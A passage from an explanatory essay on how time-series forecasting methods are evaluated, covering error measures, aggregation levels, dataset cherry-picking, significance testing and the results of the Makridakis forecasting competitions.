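Some programs skip time steps where the actual value is zero, because the MAPE would have to divide by it, so a forecast of 50 sales on a day with none adds nothing to the measured error. The MAPE also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. A forecast of 22°C on a day that reaches 20°C is 10 per cent too high, but the same forecast in Fahrenheit is only 5 per cent too high. Hewamalage and colleagues nevertheless report finding papers that use the MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1, apparently because researchers think it is a generic measure of forecast error.

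The sMAPE is less symmetric than its name suggests. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 50 has an error of 67 per cent, while a forecast of 150 has an error of only 40 per cent. In the shop, always predicting 1 or always predicting 9 gives an error of 80 per cent, and always predicting 5 gives 95 per cent, so either extreme ranks above the middle.

Many retail products sell nothing on most days. Suppose a product sells nothing on 60 per cent of days and 5 units on each of the others. Always predicting zero gives an MAE of 2, while always predicting the mean of 2 units gives 2.4, so a shop that chose its forecasts by MAE or MASE would never stock the product. Predicting the mean gives a lower MSE than predicting zero, 6 compared with 10, and also a lower RMSSE, which is why Hewamalage and colleagues recommend squared errors for such data.

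A scaled error can also become enormous when the training values hardly vary. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* describes an accidental case in which one of the 47 electricity series recorded hydroelectric generation in a part of Denmark that has none. That series raised two neural models' average MASE across all 47 to about a million, although their errors on the other series were ordinary. Removing it did not change the conclusion based on average ranks.

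A method can beat the naive forecast and still have a MASE above 1, because the denominator usually comes from one-step forecasts, while the method may be predicting many steps ahead. On a random walk with normally distributed noise, the expected absolute error of the naive forecast grows with the square root of the number of steps. Averaged over 96 steps, its MASE is about 6.6, even though it is the best possible point forecast. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* reports a MASE of 2.405 for the seasonal naive forecast on daily exchange rates.

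### Why dividing by the mean does not cure the problem

A common alternative is to divide a series' errors by its average value. The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) uses the average of the actual values over the forecast horizon, while other measures use the average of the training data. A single day without sales then doesn't make the divisor zero. But the average is a poor scale for the errors when the level of the series changes.

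Two hypothetical shops each sell 100 units a day in the test period, and the forecast for each is off by 10. The first shop sold 100 units a day throughout the training period, while the second sold 20 during the first half and 100 during the second. Dividing by the training means of 100 and 60 gives errors of 10 and 17 per cent, although both forecasts missed by the same amount. A strong trend has the same effect, because the training mean then differs from the level of sales in the test period. MASE is less affected because it divides by the average size of the change from one training value to the next, and a single jump adds little to that average when the series is long.

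Two series can also have the same mean but differ greatly in how hard they are to predict. If daily sales range from 95 to 105 units in one series and from 20 to 180 in the other, dividing the errors by the mean of 100 still lets the errors on the volatile series largely determine the average. The evaluator can correct for this by dividing by a benchmark's error instead, if the benchmark is sensible for both series.

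Saqur and colleagues warn that variables with large values dominate the MSE on datasets such as Traffic and Electricity. Standardisation largely prevents this in the usual benchmark, but not if a variable becomes more volatile after the training period. If the variable's fluctuations and forecast errors both triple in the test period, its contribution to the MSE grows ninefold.

### Averaging over series, horizons and selected cases

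Suppose a new method has half the benchmark's error on one series and twice its error on another. The average ratio is (0.5 + 2) / 2 = 1.25, so the method appears 25 per cent worse. If the roles are reversed, the benchmark appears 25 per cent worse than the method. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, argue that arithmetic averaging makes the MASE too favourable to the benchmark for a similar reason. They propose a weighted geometric mean of error ratios, which is 1 in this example.

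The geometric mean multiplies the errors together, so a method that forecasts one series perfectly gets an overall error of zero, however badly it does on the rest. Average ranks avoid this, but they ignore the size of the errors. A method that wins narrowly on nine series and has a very large error on the tenth can still have an excellent average rank.

Averaging errors over horizons can hide the fact that one model is better at short horizons and another at long ones. On ETTh2, the published MSEs of DLinear and FEDformer are nearly equal when averaged over the four usual horizons (0.431 and 0.437), but DLinear's error is 19 per cent lower than FEDformer's at 96 steps and 31 per cent higher at 720. Saqur and colleagues criticise the paper on Time-LLM, a forecaster built on a language model, for emphasising averages over horizons and leaving the results for each horizon to an appendix.

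Evaluators can also distort a comparison by averaging only over cases with a particular outcome, such as days with unusually high demand. In the shop, a forecast of 5 is right on average, but it is too low on every day with nine sales and too high on every day with one. Tichy (2023) shows in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* that this selection makes sound forecasts look biased and encourages forecasters to exaggerate. Tichy recommends grouping the cases by forecast and checking whether the average outcome in each group matches the forecast.

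### From the market total to the individual customer

An evaluator must also decide what counts as a series. A company can forecast its total sales or its sales to each customer. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) shows how much this choice can matter, using 67 months of records from Field Nation, an American marketplace where businesses hire technicians. Both authors work at the company. Its own forecast takes the value from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth.

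On the market total, this seasonal baseline came second of 19 methods, and none was significantly better. On 1,887 individual customers it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. The total is easy to forecast because customers' ups and downs largely cancel out. In a typical month the total moves by 7 per cent of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32 per cent.

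The two evaluations also differed in their methods, forecast origins and error measures, so Islam and Mohammed checked whether these explained the reversal. When both evaluations used the same 19 methods and eight origins, the baseline came second on the total and 17th on individual customers. Weighting customers by their spending raised the baseline only from 23rd to 20th of 25. Extending the horizon from six months to twelve hardly changed the ranking on individual customers.

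They then divided the customers by size into more and more groups and forecast each group's total. By average rank, the baseline was fifth of 19 with a single group, 12th with five groups, 14th with 25, 16th with 125 and 17th with 625. Its rank fell similarly when customers were assigned to groups at random. The baseline's place on the market total is less certain, since by RMSSE it came first in one of their analyses and fifth in another. Either way, it did much worse on individual customers.

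The customer data are confidential, but Islam and Mohammed repeated the test on public data from M5, a forecasting competition based on sales at ten Walmart stores. A baseline of the same kind ranked first of seven methods on total sales but last on the roughly 30,000 series for individual items in individual stores, where all six other methods were significantly better. With five foundation models added, it ranked second of 12 on total sales and was still last on the individual series. On Australian tourism data, where even the individual series are smooth, it again ranked first of seven on the total and last on the individual series, but only one other method was significantly better there. This fits the explanation that the reversal comes from irregularities in individual series that cancel out in the total.

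In the M5 competition, the leading entrants beat the benchmarks by the widest margins on highly aggregated sales and by only a few per cent on single items, so complex methods do not always gain most at the level of individual series. Islam and Mohammed attribute the difference to the methods in each comparison. Their study therefore shows that a ranking at one level of aggregation is weak evidence about the ranking at another, but not which kind of method will do better at that other level.

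Even at the level of customers, the winner depends on how the evaluator summarises the errors.

| Summary over customers and origins | Winner | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean RMSSE | DeepAR | 0.806 |
| Median RMSSE | TimesFM | 0.519 |
| Mean MASE | TimesFM | 0.926 |
| Average rank | IMAPA | 10.33 |
| Share of forecasts more accurate than the baseline's | FlowState | 76% |

DeepAR is a neural network trained on all the customers together, IMAPA is a statistical method for irregular demand, and TimesFM and FlowState are foundation models. The gaps between them are small. DeepAR's first place is also doubtful because its mean covers fewer forecasts, 10,341 compared with 11,516 for each of the other three. It needs a longer history than some customers have. The table is good evidence that all four beat the baseline, but little evidence that any one of them is the best.

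Islam and Mohammed also scored prediction intervals, ranges meant to contain the actual value with a stated probability. The score penalises wide intervals and adds a penalty when the actual value falls outside. They built every method's intervals the same way, from its past errors. On one company's data, the rank correlation between the methods' accuracy on point forecasts and on intervals was 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings. For customers who bought irregularly, it was 0.02. On the M5 data it was 0.89, and adding the foundation models did not lower it. This difference in rankings is therefore a finding about one company, and its cause is unknown.

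The paper also reports a mistake that shows how easy it is to miscalculate scaled errors. Islam and Mohammed first found that the company's rule for choosing a method for each customer did much worse than always using the baseline. But they had divided the rule's errors by the seasonal naive forecast's mean absolute error, and the other methods' errors by its root mean squared error, which is larger and so made those methods look better by comparison. With the same divisor for all methods, the rule's error was 23.5 per cent lower than the baseline's.

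### Averages that favour all-rounders

The method with the best average may not be the best on any single dataset. For example, three specialised models might each have an error of 0.2 on a different dataset and 0.5 on the other two, while a fourth model has an error of 0.3 on all three. The fourth has the lowest average error, 0.3 compared with 0.4 for each of the others, but a different specialised model beats it on each dataset.

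Saqur and colleagues make this argument with a thought experiment in which one of them competes for the title of best athlete against eight stars of running, cricket, football and chess, including Usain Bolt and Magnus Carlsen. The researcher wins with a weighted score of 0.98 to Carlsen's 0.96. The comparison is deliberately contrived, and chatbots estimated how the stars would perform outside their own sports. The researcher also wins without the weights. A plain average of the percentiles in the paper's table is 94 for the researcher and 58 for Cristiano Ronaldo, the highest-scoring star. The researcher does rank first on one measure in the table, assists per football match.

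Having the best average score across datasets is misleading only if someone takes it as proof that the method is best on each dataset. A retailer that needs one method for thousands of products may well want the method with the best average, but a hospital forecasting its own admissions should want the one that does best on series like its own.

Saqur and colleagues compare the behaviour of large forecasting models with Stein's paradox, a statistical result about estimating several unrelated quantities from one noisy measurement of each. If there are at least three quantities, and the noise is independent and normal with the same known variance, the James–Stein estimator has a lower total expected squared error than the obvious method of using each measurement as the estimate of its own quantity. The estimator pulls all the measurements towards a common point by an amount that depends on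 the data.

A simpler version, which halves every measurement, shows how the total can improve while one estimate gets worse. If the noise has a variance of 1, the expected squared error for a quantity with true value θ changes from 1 to

0.25 + 0.25θ²

When nine quantities equal 0 and one equals 3, the total error falls from 10 to 4.75, but the error for the quantity equal to 3 rises from 1 to 2.5.

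The parallel with Stein's paradox is reasonable for a model trained on many series at once. Training minimises the model's average error, and what it learns from typical series may improve most forecasts but worsen those for an unusual series. The parallel applies less well to networks trained separately on each dataset, because they learn nothing from the other datasets. The athlete comparison does not illustrate Stein's paradox either, because chess results do not improve an estimate of the researcher's running speed.

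There is also no theorem for forecasting networks like the one for the James–Stein estimator, and Saqur and colleagues do not test whether their gains come from this kind of pulling together. Even if the gains did come from it, they would be real, because the James–Stein estimator does lower the total error. The parallel is a good argument for publishing results for each dataset, but it does not show that a lead on the average is spurious.

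Real results are usually less extreme than the thought experiment. In Islam and Mohammed's study, DeepAR had the best overall mean and led in two of the four customer classes, but it was not among the top three for customers who bought at irregular intervals.

### Whether rankings agree on large collections

The choice of measure may rarely matter in practice. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* (2021), by Koutsandreas and colleagues, compared the common measures in a large empirical study of average ranks and found "only small discrepancies" between them, especially between measures of the same type, such as two percentage errors. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the study also found that training on one measure and scoring on another made little difference to accuracy.

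More recent evidence partly supports this. *QuitoBench* (2026) ranked models by MSE and by MAE in 232,200 tests. Crossformer had the best average rank on both measures, but the same model won on both in only 54.4 per cent of the tests. These disagreements largely cancel out when ranks are averaged over so many tests.

This is a good reason not to distrust every large benchmark over its error measure. But when a paper tests on seven or eight datasets and reports leads of one or two per cent, a few disagreements between measures can decide which method comes first. Agreement between measures also does not rule out a poor choice of aggregation level. On the M5 data, replacing RMSSE with MASE left the baseline's rankings unchanged, but moving from total sales to single items took the baseline from first to last.

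The agreement is also weaker for series with many zeros. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (2013) reviews conflicting studies of Croston's method, a standard technique for such data, and cites the view that the results depend on the data and the error measure. It proposes rejecting any measure that does not rank Croston's method above exponential smoothing, and exponential smoothing above always predicting zero. The paper justifies this by the method's long popularity with practitioners and accepts that other researchers may disagree. Rejecting measures that favour constant zeros is sensible, because such forecasts are useless to a shop. But a measure chosen because it ranks Croston's method first cannot provide independent evidence that the method is better.

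## Selected datasets and differences due to chance

Even when each comparison is fair, a worse forecasting method can appear better by chance if researchers make many comparisons and report the most favourable one. They may do this without being dishonest, since someone who tries ten ideas will naturally write up the one that worked.

### Ten worthless models and a winner

On a random walk, the naive forecast has the lowest expected squared error, but a test only measures the average error on a limited sample. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of σ, and a model departs from the naive forecast by 0.1σ at every step, upwards or downwards at random. If ε is the noise at one step and d the departure, the model's squared error minus that of the naive forecast is

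(ε − d)² − ε² = d² − 2dε

Here d² is always 0.01σ², while 2dε averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.2σ². Over 100 one-step tests, the d² terms add up to σ², and the sum of the 2dε terms has a standard deviation of 0.2σ² × √100 = 2σ². The model therefore beats the naive forecast whenever the second sum differs from zero by more than half a standard deviation in the model's favour. With normally distributed noise, that happens 31 per cent of the time.

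If ten such models choose their directions independently, the chance that at least one of them wins is

1 − 0.69¹⁰ ≈ 0.975

The best of the ten will typically have an MSE about 2 per cent below that of the naive forecast, even though each of them should have an MSE 1 per cent above it in the long run. Many published improvements are no larger than that.

Chance wins are less likely in a longer test. With 1,000 steps, each model wins 6 per cent of the time, and at least one of ten wins 44 per cent of the time. With 10,000 steps, a win is practically impossible. But the number of test windows in a forecasting paper can make the test seem longer than it is, because the windows can overlap. The ETTh2 test period contains 2,545 windows with a horizon of 336 hours, but only eight would fit without overlapping.

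Readers see the same spurious winners if ten groups each test one model and only the groups with successful results publish.

### Choosing the datasets

Researchers can also select which datasets to report. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Cerqueira and colleagues (2025) evaluated classical and deep-learning methods on a varied collection of benchmark datasets and examined how the rankings changed when they used only some of the datasets. Most studies report results on four datasets, according to the paper. Choosing four datasets to favour a particular method could rank it first for 46 per cent of the methods and in the top three for 77 per cent. The choice of datasets strongly affected the rankings of recent deep-learning methods and had less effect on those of classical methods.

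These percentages show how much freedom an author has, but not how many authors exploit it. A researcher may have a good reason to leave out a dataset, for example because exchange rates are unpredictable or the illness record is short. But if the researcher decides after seeing the results, the omission can favour the new method as much as deliberate cherry-picking would.

Roque and colleagues also found that testing on six datasets instead of three lowers the risk of naming the wrong method as the best by about 40 per cent. Adding three datasets takes little effort, but about 60 per cent of the risk remains. They presumably took the best method to be the one that won on their full collection of datasets, which is itself a selection.

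### Five successive champions

Between 2022 and 2024, researchers introduced DLinear, PatchTST, iTransformer, TimeMixer and TimeXer, and presented each as an improvement on earlier models. Moretti and colleagues describe the field as stuck in a loop in which papers claim the best results for new architectures that newer ones quickly displace. If these claims held generally, TimeXer, a transformer from 2024, should beat DLinear on almost every dataset.

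Brigato and colleagues retrained all five models on 14 datasets. Seven came from the long-horizon benchmark, and the other seven were larger and included recordings of brain activity, air quality and pedestrian numbers. They tuned the settings of every model and trained the final versions three times. TimeXer had a lower average MSE than DLinear on seven of the 14 datasets.

That study involved more than 3,500 trained networks. Brigato, Morand and colleagues (2026) enlarged it to eight models and about 5,000 networks in *There Are No Champions in Supervised Long-Term Time Series Forecasting*. They again concluded that slight changes to the set-up or the error measure undermine the belief that newly published models advance the state of the art. The figures below are from the 2025 version.

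| Model | Average MSE, all 14 datasets | Average MSE without MotorImagery | Average rank among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| DLinear | 0.797 | 0.505 | 3.21 |
| PatchTST | 0.738 | 0.505 | 2.93 |
| iTransformer | 0.570 | 0.483 | 2.93 |
| TimeMixer | 2,408 | 2,593 | 3.00 |
| TimeXer | 0.712 | 0.486 | 2.93 |

iTransformer leads TimeXer by 20 per cent on average MSE, but nearly all of this lead comes from MotorImagery, a set of brain recordings on which errors are several times larger than on most of the other datasets. Without it, the lead shrinks to 0.6 per cent. Comparing each model's best training run instead of the average of three puts TimeXer ahead, at 0.473 to 0.477.

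A single horizon can affect an average just as much. TimeMixer's average MSE of 2,408 is due almost entirely to its 336-day forecasts of exchange rates, where its MSE was 134,815. The best of its three runs had an MSE of 1.58, so at least one of the others must have failed badly. Without this result, one of 56, TimeMixer's average would be about 0.8.

DLinear also did poorly on exchange rates at 336 days, with an MSE of 2.21, and ranked fourth of the five models across all four horizons. Without that horizon, it ranks first, with an average error of 0.297, about half that of the next-best model. Yet at 96, 192 and 336 days, all five models had larger errors than Hewamalage and colleagues reported for the naive forecast.

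The errors for each dataset also make it possible to repeat the cherry-picking exercise. There are 1,001 ways to choose four datasets out of 14, and each of the five models comes first in at least one of those selections.

| Model | A choice of four datasets that puts it first | Its average rank on them |
|---|---|---|
| DLinear | ETTm2, AustraliaRainfall, KDDCup2018, BenzeneConcentration | 1.13 |
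| PatchTST | ETTh1, ETTm1, ETTm2, PedestrianCounts | 1.25 |
| TimeXer | Weather, Exchange, TDBrain, AustraliaRainfall | 1.25 |
| iTransformer | MotorImagery, BeijingAir, ETTh1, Exchange | 1.50 |
| TimeMixer | ETTh2, BenzeneConcentration, KDDCup2018, PedestrianCounts | 1.63 |

None of these choices would look odd in a paper. PatchTST's consists of three ETT datasets and one on pedestrians.

Choosing which models to include has a similar effect. Brigato and colleagues point out that removing iTransformer from their comparison would make TimeXer the best model by average error. They also note that the TimeXer paper did not include TimeMixer as a baseline, although it was available at the time.

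Small sets of results are also a weak basis for general rules about which model suits which data. Shao and colleagues, who built the benchmark BasicTS+, had recommended linear models for data without clear patterns, such as exchange rates. Brigato and colleagues object that PatchTST, which Shao and colleagues left out of that analysis, does better than DLinear on the Exchange dataset. But they base this on 96-day forecasts, where PatchTST has an MSE of 0.0953 and DLinear 0.0963. A difference of 1 per cent on one dataset is not enough to show which model suits such data, and at 720 days DLinear was far better.

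### The Friedman test and iPatch

Brigato and colleagues built a model, iPatch, to show how easily a new model can rank first. It combines ideas from iTransformer and PatchTST. It divides the look-back window into cycles, usually one day long, and relates the variables to one another before doing the same with the cycles. Among six models on the 14 datasets, iPatch had the best average rank, 3.07, ahead of TimeXer at 3.43. It also had the second-lowest average MSE and MAE. Many papers use this kind of evidence to claim that their model is better than others.

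The Friedman test checks whether average ranks differ by more than chance would produce. The evaluator ranks k methods on each of N datasets and calculates each method's average rank, R_j. If the methods are equally good, every average rank should be close to (k + 1)/2. The test statistic measures how far they are from this:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × [ΣR_j² − k(k + 1)²/4]

With six models and 14 datasets, the factor in front is 4 and the term subtracted is 73.5. The squared average ranks add up to 73.79, so the statistic is 1.14. If all six models were equally good, the probability of ranks at least this uneven would be 0.95. This probability is the p-value, and researchers usually call a difference significant only if it is below 0.05.

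iPatch's lead is in fact smaller than luck alone would normally provide. If six equally good models competed on 14 datasets, the luckiest would on average have a rank of about 2.9, which is better than iPatch's 3.07.

Brigato and colleagues then compared the models in pairs with the sign test, which counts how many datasets each model wins. Two equally good models should each win about half. The paper counts only one of the 15 pairs as significantly different, with iPatch beating iTransformer on 11 of the 14 datasets (p-value of 0.05). It presents this result as an example of a reliable claim about a new model.

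The evidence for that claim is weaker than it seems. If each of the 14 comparisons were a fair coin toss, the chance of a particular model winning at least 11 would be 2.9 per cent, and the chance of either model doing so would be 5.7 per cent. With 15 independent pairs of equally good models, the chance of at least one result this lopsided would be 59 per cent. This is only a rough guide, because the pairs share models and are not independent. In the paper's favour, iPatch was designed as an upgrade of iTransformer, so this pair was a natural one to examine.

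### Why few papers test their results

Large comparisons often omit significance tests too. According to Brigato and colleagues, the code library TSLib reports averages over datasets, while BasicTS+ and TFB, the benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, count each model's wins. None of the three includes a statistical test.

The standard test for two forecasting methods is the Diebold–Mariano test, which uses the individual errors instead of one result per dataset. Let L be the loss, such as the squared or absolute error, and let d_t be the difference between the two methods' losses at time t. The test divides the average difference by its standard error:

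d_t = L(e₁ₜ) − L(e₂ₜ)

DM = d̄ / √(V/n)

Here d̄ is the average of the n differences, and V is their variance, adjusted for correlation between neighbouring errors when forecasts reach several steps ahead. If the methods have the same expected loss and n is large, DM roughly follows a standard normal distribution, so a value above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

The test would have ruled out most of the spurious winners on the random walk. At least one of the ten models beats the naive forecast 97.5 per cent of the time, but at least one beats it by a statistically significant margin only about 7 per cent of the time.

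Researchers have practical reasons for omitting the test. It requires both methods' errors at every time step, and an author who copies a competing method's average error from an older paper does not have them. Overlapping windows also make the errors strongly correlated, so V is hard to estimate. Incentives are probably at least as important. If reviewers accept a table without a test, an author gains nothing by running one and may have to drop a claim.

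### Too few datasets

A significance test on only a handful of datasets is unlikely to detect a difference between methods. With four datasets, even a method that wins on all of them gets a p-value of 0.125 in a two-sided sign test, because four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. With five datasets, the p-value is 0.063. A method must win on at least six datasets to reach significance at the 0.05 level, so a typical study, which uses four, can't show by this test that a method is generally better, whatever the results.

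Fourteen datasets are better but still not many, and a method has to win on at least 12 of them. Suppose a new method is better than its rival on 70 per cent of datasets of the relevant kind, which would be a valuable improvement. It would have only a 16 per cent chance of winning on 12 or more of the 14. To detect such an advantage four times out of five, a study would need roughly 50 datasets.

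The calculation also assumes that the datasets are independent. The four ETT datasets are not, since the hourly and 15-minute versions record the same transformers. A model that does well on one version will probably do well on the other, so winning on both is weaker evidence than winning on two unrelated datasets.

### Tens of thousands of errors

The opposite problem arises when a test pools errors from many series. Islam and Mohammed used the Diebold–Mariano test to compare other methods with their company's baseline. They found no method significantly better on the market total, using 126 errors, but 19 better and four worse on individual customers, using 66,068 pooled errors. The M5 retail data show the same contrast, with 120 errors for total sales and 1,395,906 for single items.

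The formula explains part of this, because DM grows with the square root of n. Going from 126 errors to 66,068 makes DM about 23 times larger if the average difference and its variability stay the same. For a difference equal to one hundredth of its standard deviation, which would rarely matter, DM is 0.11 with 126 errors, 2.6 with 66,068 and 11.8 with 1,395,906.

Islam and Mohammed conclude that the amount of pooled error "decides what it reports". This goes too far, because the baseline also became much less accurate relative to the other methods when they evaluated individual customers. Another of their checks shows that the choice of data matters as well as the number of series. When they cut the M5 data to 304 series, three to six of the six rival methods remained significantly better than the baseline. On the Australian tourism data, which also have 304 series, only one was.

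Pooling errors can also exaggerate the amount of evidence. A bad month for the whole market affects thousands of customers at once, so their errors are not thousands of independent observations. To allow for this, Islam and Mohammed averaged the differences over customers within each month and ran the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods remained significantly better, but a smaller advantage might not have remained significant.

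Even a highly significant test result can contradict the ranking. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, had a mean RMSSE of 0.908 on the customers, compared with 1.090 for the baseline. Yet the Diebold–Mariano test, which used absolute errors, found LightGBM significantly worse than the baseline. More data make a test better at detecting a difference in the chosen loss, but that loss may still be the wrong one to use.

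As a remedy, Islam and Mohammed recommend reporting how far apart the methods' average ranks are, along with the Nemenyi critical difference, the smallest gap in average rank that counts as significant. They argue that this measure "does not inflate with the number of series". That is true of the gap itself but not of the critical difference, which is

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

where q depends on the number of methods and the significance level. As N grows, the critical difference shrinks, so with enough series a trivial gap in rank also becomes significant. Their own figures show the effect. The critical difference was 0.37 when each customer could count at up to eight forecast origins, and 0.92 when each counted only once.

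The advice to report the gaps is still good. IMAPA led on individual customers with an average rank of 10.33, and six other methods are indistinguishable from it by the more cautious critical difference of 0.92. They include three foundation models and a simple weighted average of recent months. The baseline's average rank was 16.84. A company can learn from these gaps, but not from a column of p-values below 0.0001, that replacing the baseline matters much more than which of the seven leading methods it chooses.

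Resampling can also show how stable a ranking is. Islam and Mohammed randomly resampled their customers 2,000 times, and the baseline ranked 23rd in 1,992 of the samples.

### When a test finds no difference

Failing to find a difference between methods does not show that they are equal, so the Friedman test run by Brigato and colleagues does not demonstrate, as they write, that "there is actually no real champion". With 14 datasets, a test could easily miss a worthwhile improvement, as the figure of 16 per cent shows. To establish that two methods are practically equal, a researcher would have to decide how large a difference matters and then show that the data rule out a difference of that size.

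The sizes of the errors support their conclusion better than the p-value does. On ten of the 14 datasets, the worst of the four models newer than DLinear had an MSE less than 10 per cent above that of the best, and the models' ranking changed from one dataset to the next. On MotorImagery, however, iTransformer's error was less than half that of any other model in the original five. The evidence therefore fits the view that no model is best in general, but it does not show that the choice of model never matters.

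The objection also does not support the original claims. An author who claims that a new method is better has to provide evidence, and a lead that chance could easily have produced is not enough. Such a lead may still be real, though, so the number of papers without a significance test does not show how many results are spurious.

When a test finds no difference between forecasts, readers could interpret the result more easily if evaluators stated the smallest difference the test could detect. In the random-walk example, the naive forecast's MSE is 1 per cent lower than each model's in the long run, and a test would need about 3,100 steps to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this. *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish* (2026) reports that no forecasting leaderboard states the smallest difference it could detect, although two, fev-bench and TS-Arena, publish intervals that show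 the uncertainty of their results.

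## Whether a common standard prevents spurious results

Hewamalage and colleagues attribute spurious results to the lack of an accepted standard. If they are right, such results should be rarer where forecasters work under common rules. The Makridakis competitions can be compared with the long-horizon benchmark. The competition organisers set the rules and score every entry themselves. The benchmark's users have shared datasets, horizons and error measures since 2021, but they score their own methods. The comparison is rough because the two also differ in data, participants and prize money.

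### The early Makridakis competitions

Spyros Makridakis, a forecasting researcher at the University of Nicosia, has organised forecasting competitions with colleagues since the early 1980s. The organisers publish the beginning of each time series and withhold the end. Entrants forecast the withheld values, and the organisers use the same measure to score all the entries and the benchmark methods that they run themselves.

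The competitions grew out of a 1979 study by Makridakis and Hibon, which found that simple methods were at least as accurate as sophisticated ones. According to Makridakis and Petropoulos (2020), in *The M4 competition*, even a seasonally adjusted naive forecast slightly outperformed the Box–Jenkins method of fitting ARIMA models, then the most popular approach to statistical forecasting. Academic statisticians did not welcome this finding. The first two competitions had similar results. Theta, another simple method, won the third, M3, with an average sMAPE of 13.0 per cent, compared with 14.0 for Box–Jenkins, 14.1 for a neural network and 15.5 for the seasonally adjusted naive forecast.

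Statisticians therefore placed too much confidence in complex methods before machine-learning researchers took up forecasting. The statisticians of 1979 knew their subject well, but it took a test under common rules to show that their favourite method had no advantage.

### Machine learning on the M3 data

Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2018), in *Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, compared eight statistical methods with ten machine-learning methods. An article in *Neural Networks* prompted the study by reporting stock-price forecasts that seemed too accurate for series so close to random walks. Makridakis and colleagues asked both authors and the journal's editor for the details needed to replicate the results, but never received them. They also complain that hundreds of papers had proposed new algorithms on weak evidence. These papers typically used one or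 a few series, forecast only a short way ahead and included no established method for comparison.

The study used 1,045 monthly series from M3. Each method forecast the last 18 months of a series from the earlier months. Makridakis and colleagues first tested all the methods on forecasts one month ahead, then tested the two best machine-learning methods, both small neural networks, over the full 18 months. The table shows average errors over those 18 months for the best versions of the networks and for some of the statistical methods.

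| Method | sMAPE (%) | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Theta | 10.89 | 0.90 |
| Damped exponential smoothing | 11.02 | 0.92 |
| Simple exponential smoothing | 11.26 | 0.97 |
| ARIMA | 11.28 | 0.89 |
| Bayesian neural network | 12.09 | 0.93 |
| Multilayer perceptron | 12.29 | 0.96 |
| Seasonally adjusted naive forecast | 12.77 | 1.05 |

The best statistical methods won on both measures. The abstract describes machine learning as "dominated" on both, which is too strong because both networks had a lower MASE than simple exponential smoothing.

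Commenters on Andrew Gelman's blog objected that the study's comparison was unfair to machine learning. One pointed out that some of the networks ran on software last updated in 1995, and complained that Makridakis and colleagues had picked statistical methods that had already done well in M3 and then tested them on M3 data. The second complaint is reasonable for Theta, but it does not explain the whole result. Simple exponential smoothing had done worse than the neural network in M3, yet it beat both networks in the study on sMAPE.

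Makridakis and colleagues also gave machine learning an advantage by choosing the data preparation that gave the multilayer perceptron the lowest errors on the test months, but the perceptron still lost.

The objection about dated networks is harder to answer. Each network learned from 63 to 108 values of a single series, and most took no more than the last five values as inputs. The study is therefore good evidence against small networks trained on one short series, but weak evidence about large networks trained on many series. Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2023) returned to the M3 data with newer networks in *Statistical, machine learning and deep learning forecasting methods*. Combinations of these networks beat most of the standard methods but required much more computation.

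### M4 and M5

In the next two competitions, methods that learn from many series at once came out ahead.

| | M4 (2018) | M5 (2020) |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 100,000, mostly unrelated | 42,840, all from Walmart's sales |
| Score | sMAPE and MASE combined | RMSSE weighted by sales value |
| Benchmark | Average of three forms of exponential smoothing | Exponential smoothing of each product in each store |
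| Winner | Neural network combined with exponential smoothing | Average of models based on decision trees |
| Winner's lead over the benchmark | 9.4% (sMAPE) | 22.4% |
| Entries that beat the benchmark | 16 | 415 of 5,507 |

Pure machine-learning methods still did poorly in M4. According to *The M4 Competition* (2018), none of the six entered beat the benchmark, and only one beat the seasonally adjusted naive forecast. Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, submitted the winning method. The runner-up used a learning algorithm to weight eight forecasts, seven of them statistical.

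Six entries, however, are too few to judge a whole field. *Forecasting with sktime* (2020), a paper by that software library's developers, later reran and extended the M4 comparison. On the hourly series, simple machine-learning methods outperformed the statistical ones and came close to the winner. A competition also tests only the methods people enter, and entering M4 took a lot of work. The University of Nicosia's *The M competitions and their far reaching contributions* reports that only 50 of 248 participants submitted forecasts for all 100,000 series.

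M5 ran on Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete for prizes. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) describe it in *The M5 Accuracy competition* as the first of their competitions in which all the top methods were pure machine learning and significantly better than every statistical benchmark. The winner, a South Korean undergraduate, built 220 models with LightGBM and forecast each series with the average of six of them. The third-placed team averaged 43 neural networks.

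The main difference from the 2018 study was probably how much data each model could learn from. M5 entrants had 1,913 days of sales for 30,490 combinations of product and store, or up to 58 million values. Nearly all the leading teams trained models on many of these series together.

Makridakis and his co-organisers reported in 2018 that machine learning had lost, and two years later that it had won. This is good evidence that their rules can reveal a real gain as well as a false one. They had also sent a journal editor ten predictions about M5 five days before it began, so that they could not adjust their expectations afterwards.

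### What the M5 margin means

The winner's lead of 22.4 per cent depends heavily on the scoring. M5 gave equal weight to 12 levels of aggregation, from Walmart's total sales down to single products in single stores. The total, which is one series, therefore counted as much as the lowest level, which contains 71 per cent of all the series. The top 50 teams beat exponential smoothing by an average of 40 per cent on the total but by about 3 per cent on the three lowest levels.

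In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) counted the series on which each method did better, instead of averaging errors across series. The winner had a lower MSE than exponential smoothing on 58.5 per cent of the series, and exponential smoothing beat all five leading entries on 19.3 per cent. Kolassa, who works on retail forecasting at the software company SAP, also doubts that Walmart, whose sales the competition used, is a typical retailer. Walmart relies little on promotions, so simple methods can forecast its sales more easily. At other retailers, a method that can take promotions into account might improve more on simple methods.

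Exponential smoothing used only past sales, while the winning models also used prices, promotions and special events. Part of their margin may therefore come from the extra inputs and not from the learning algorithm.

Kolassa points out that only 7.5 per cent of teams beat exponential smoothing, and half-seriously offers this as a newcomer's chance of doing so. That is probably too pessimistic, because more than half the teams (2,939 of 5,507) submitted forecasts only during the practice phase. Even if all 415 successful teams submitted in the final phase, the success rate in that phase would be 16 per cent, which is still low against a method that a retailer can run with standard software.

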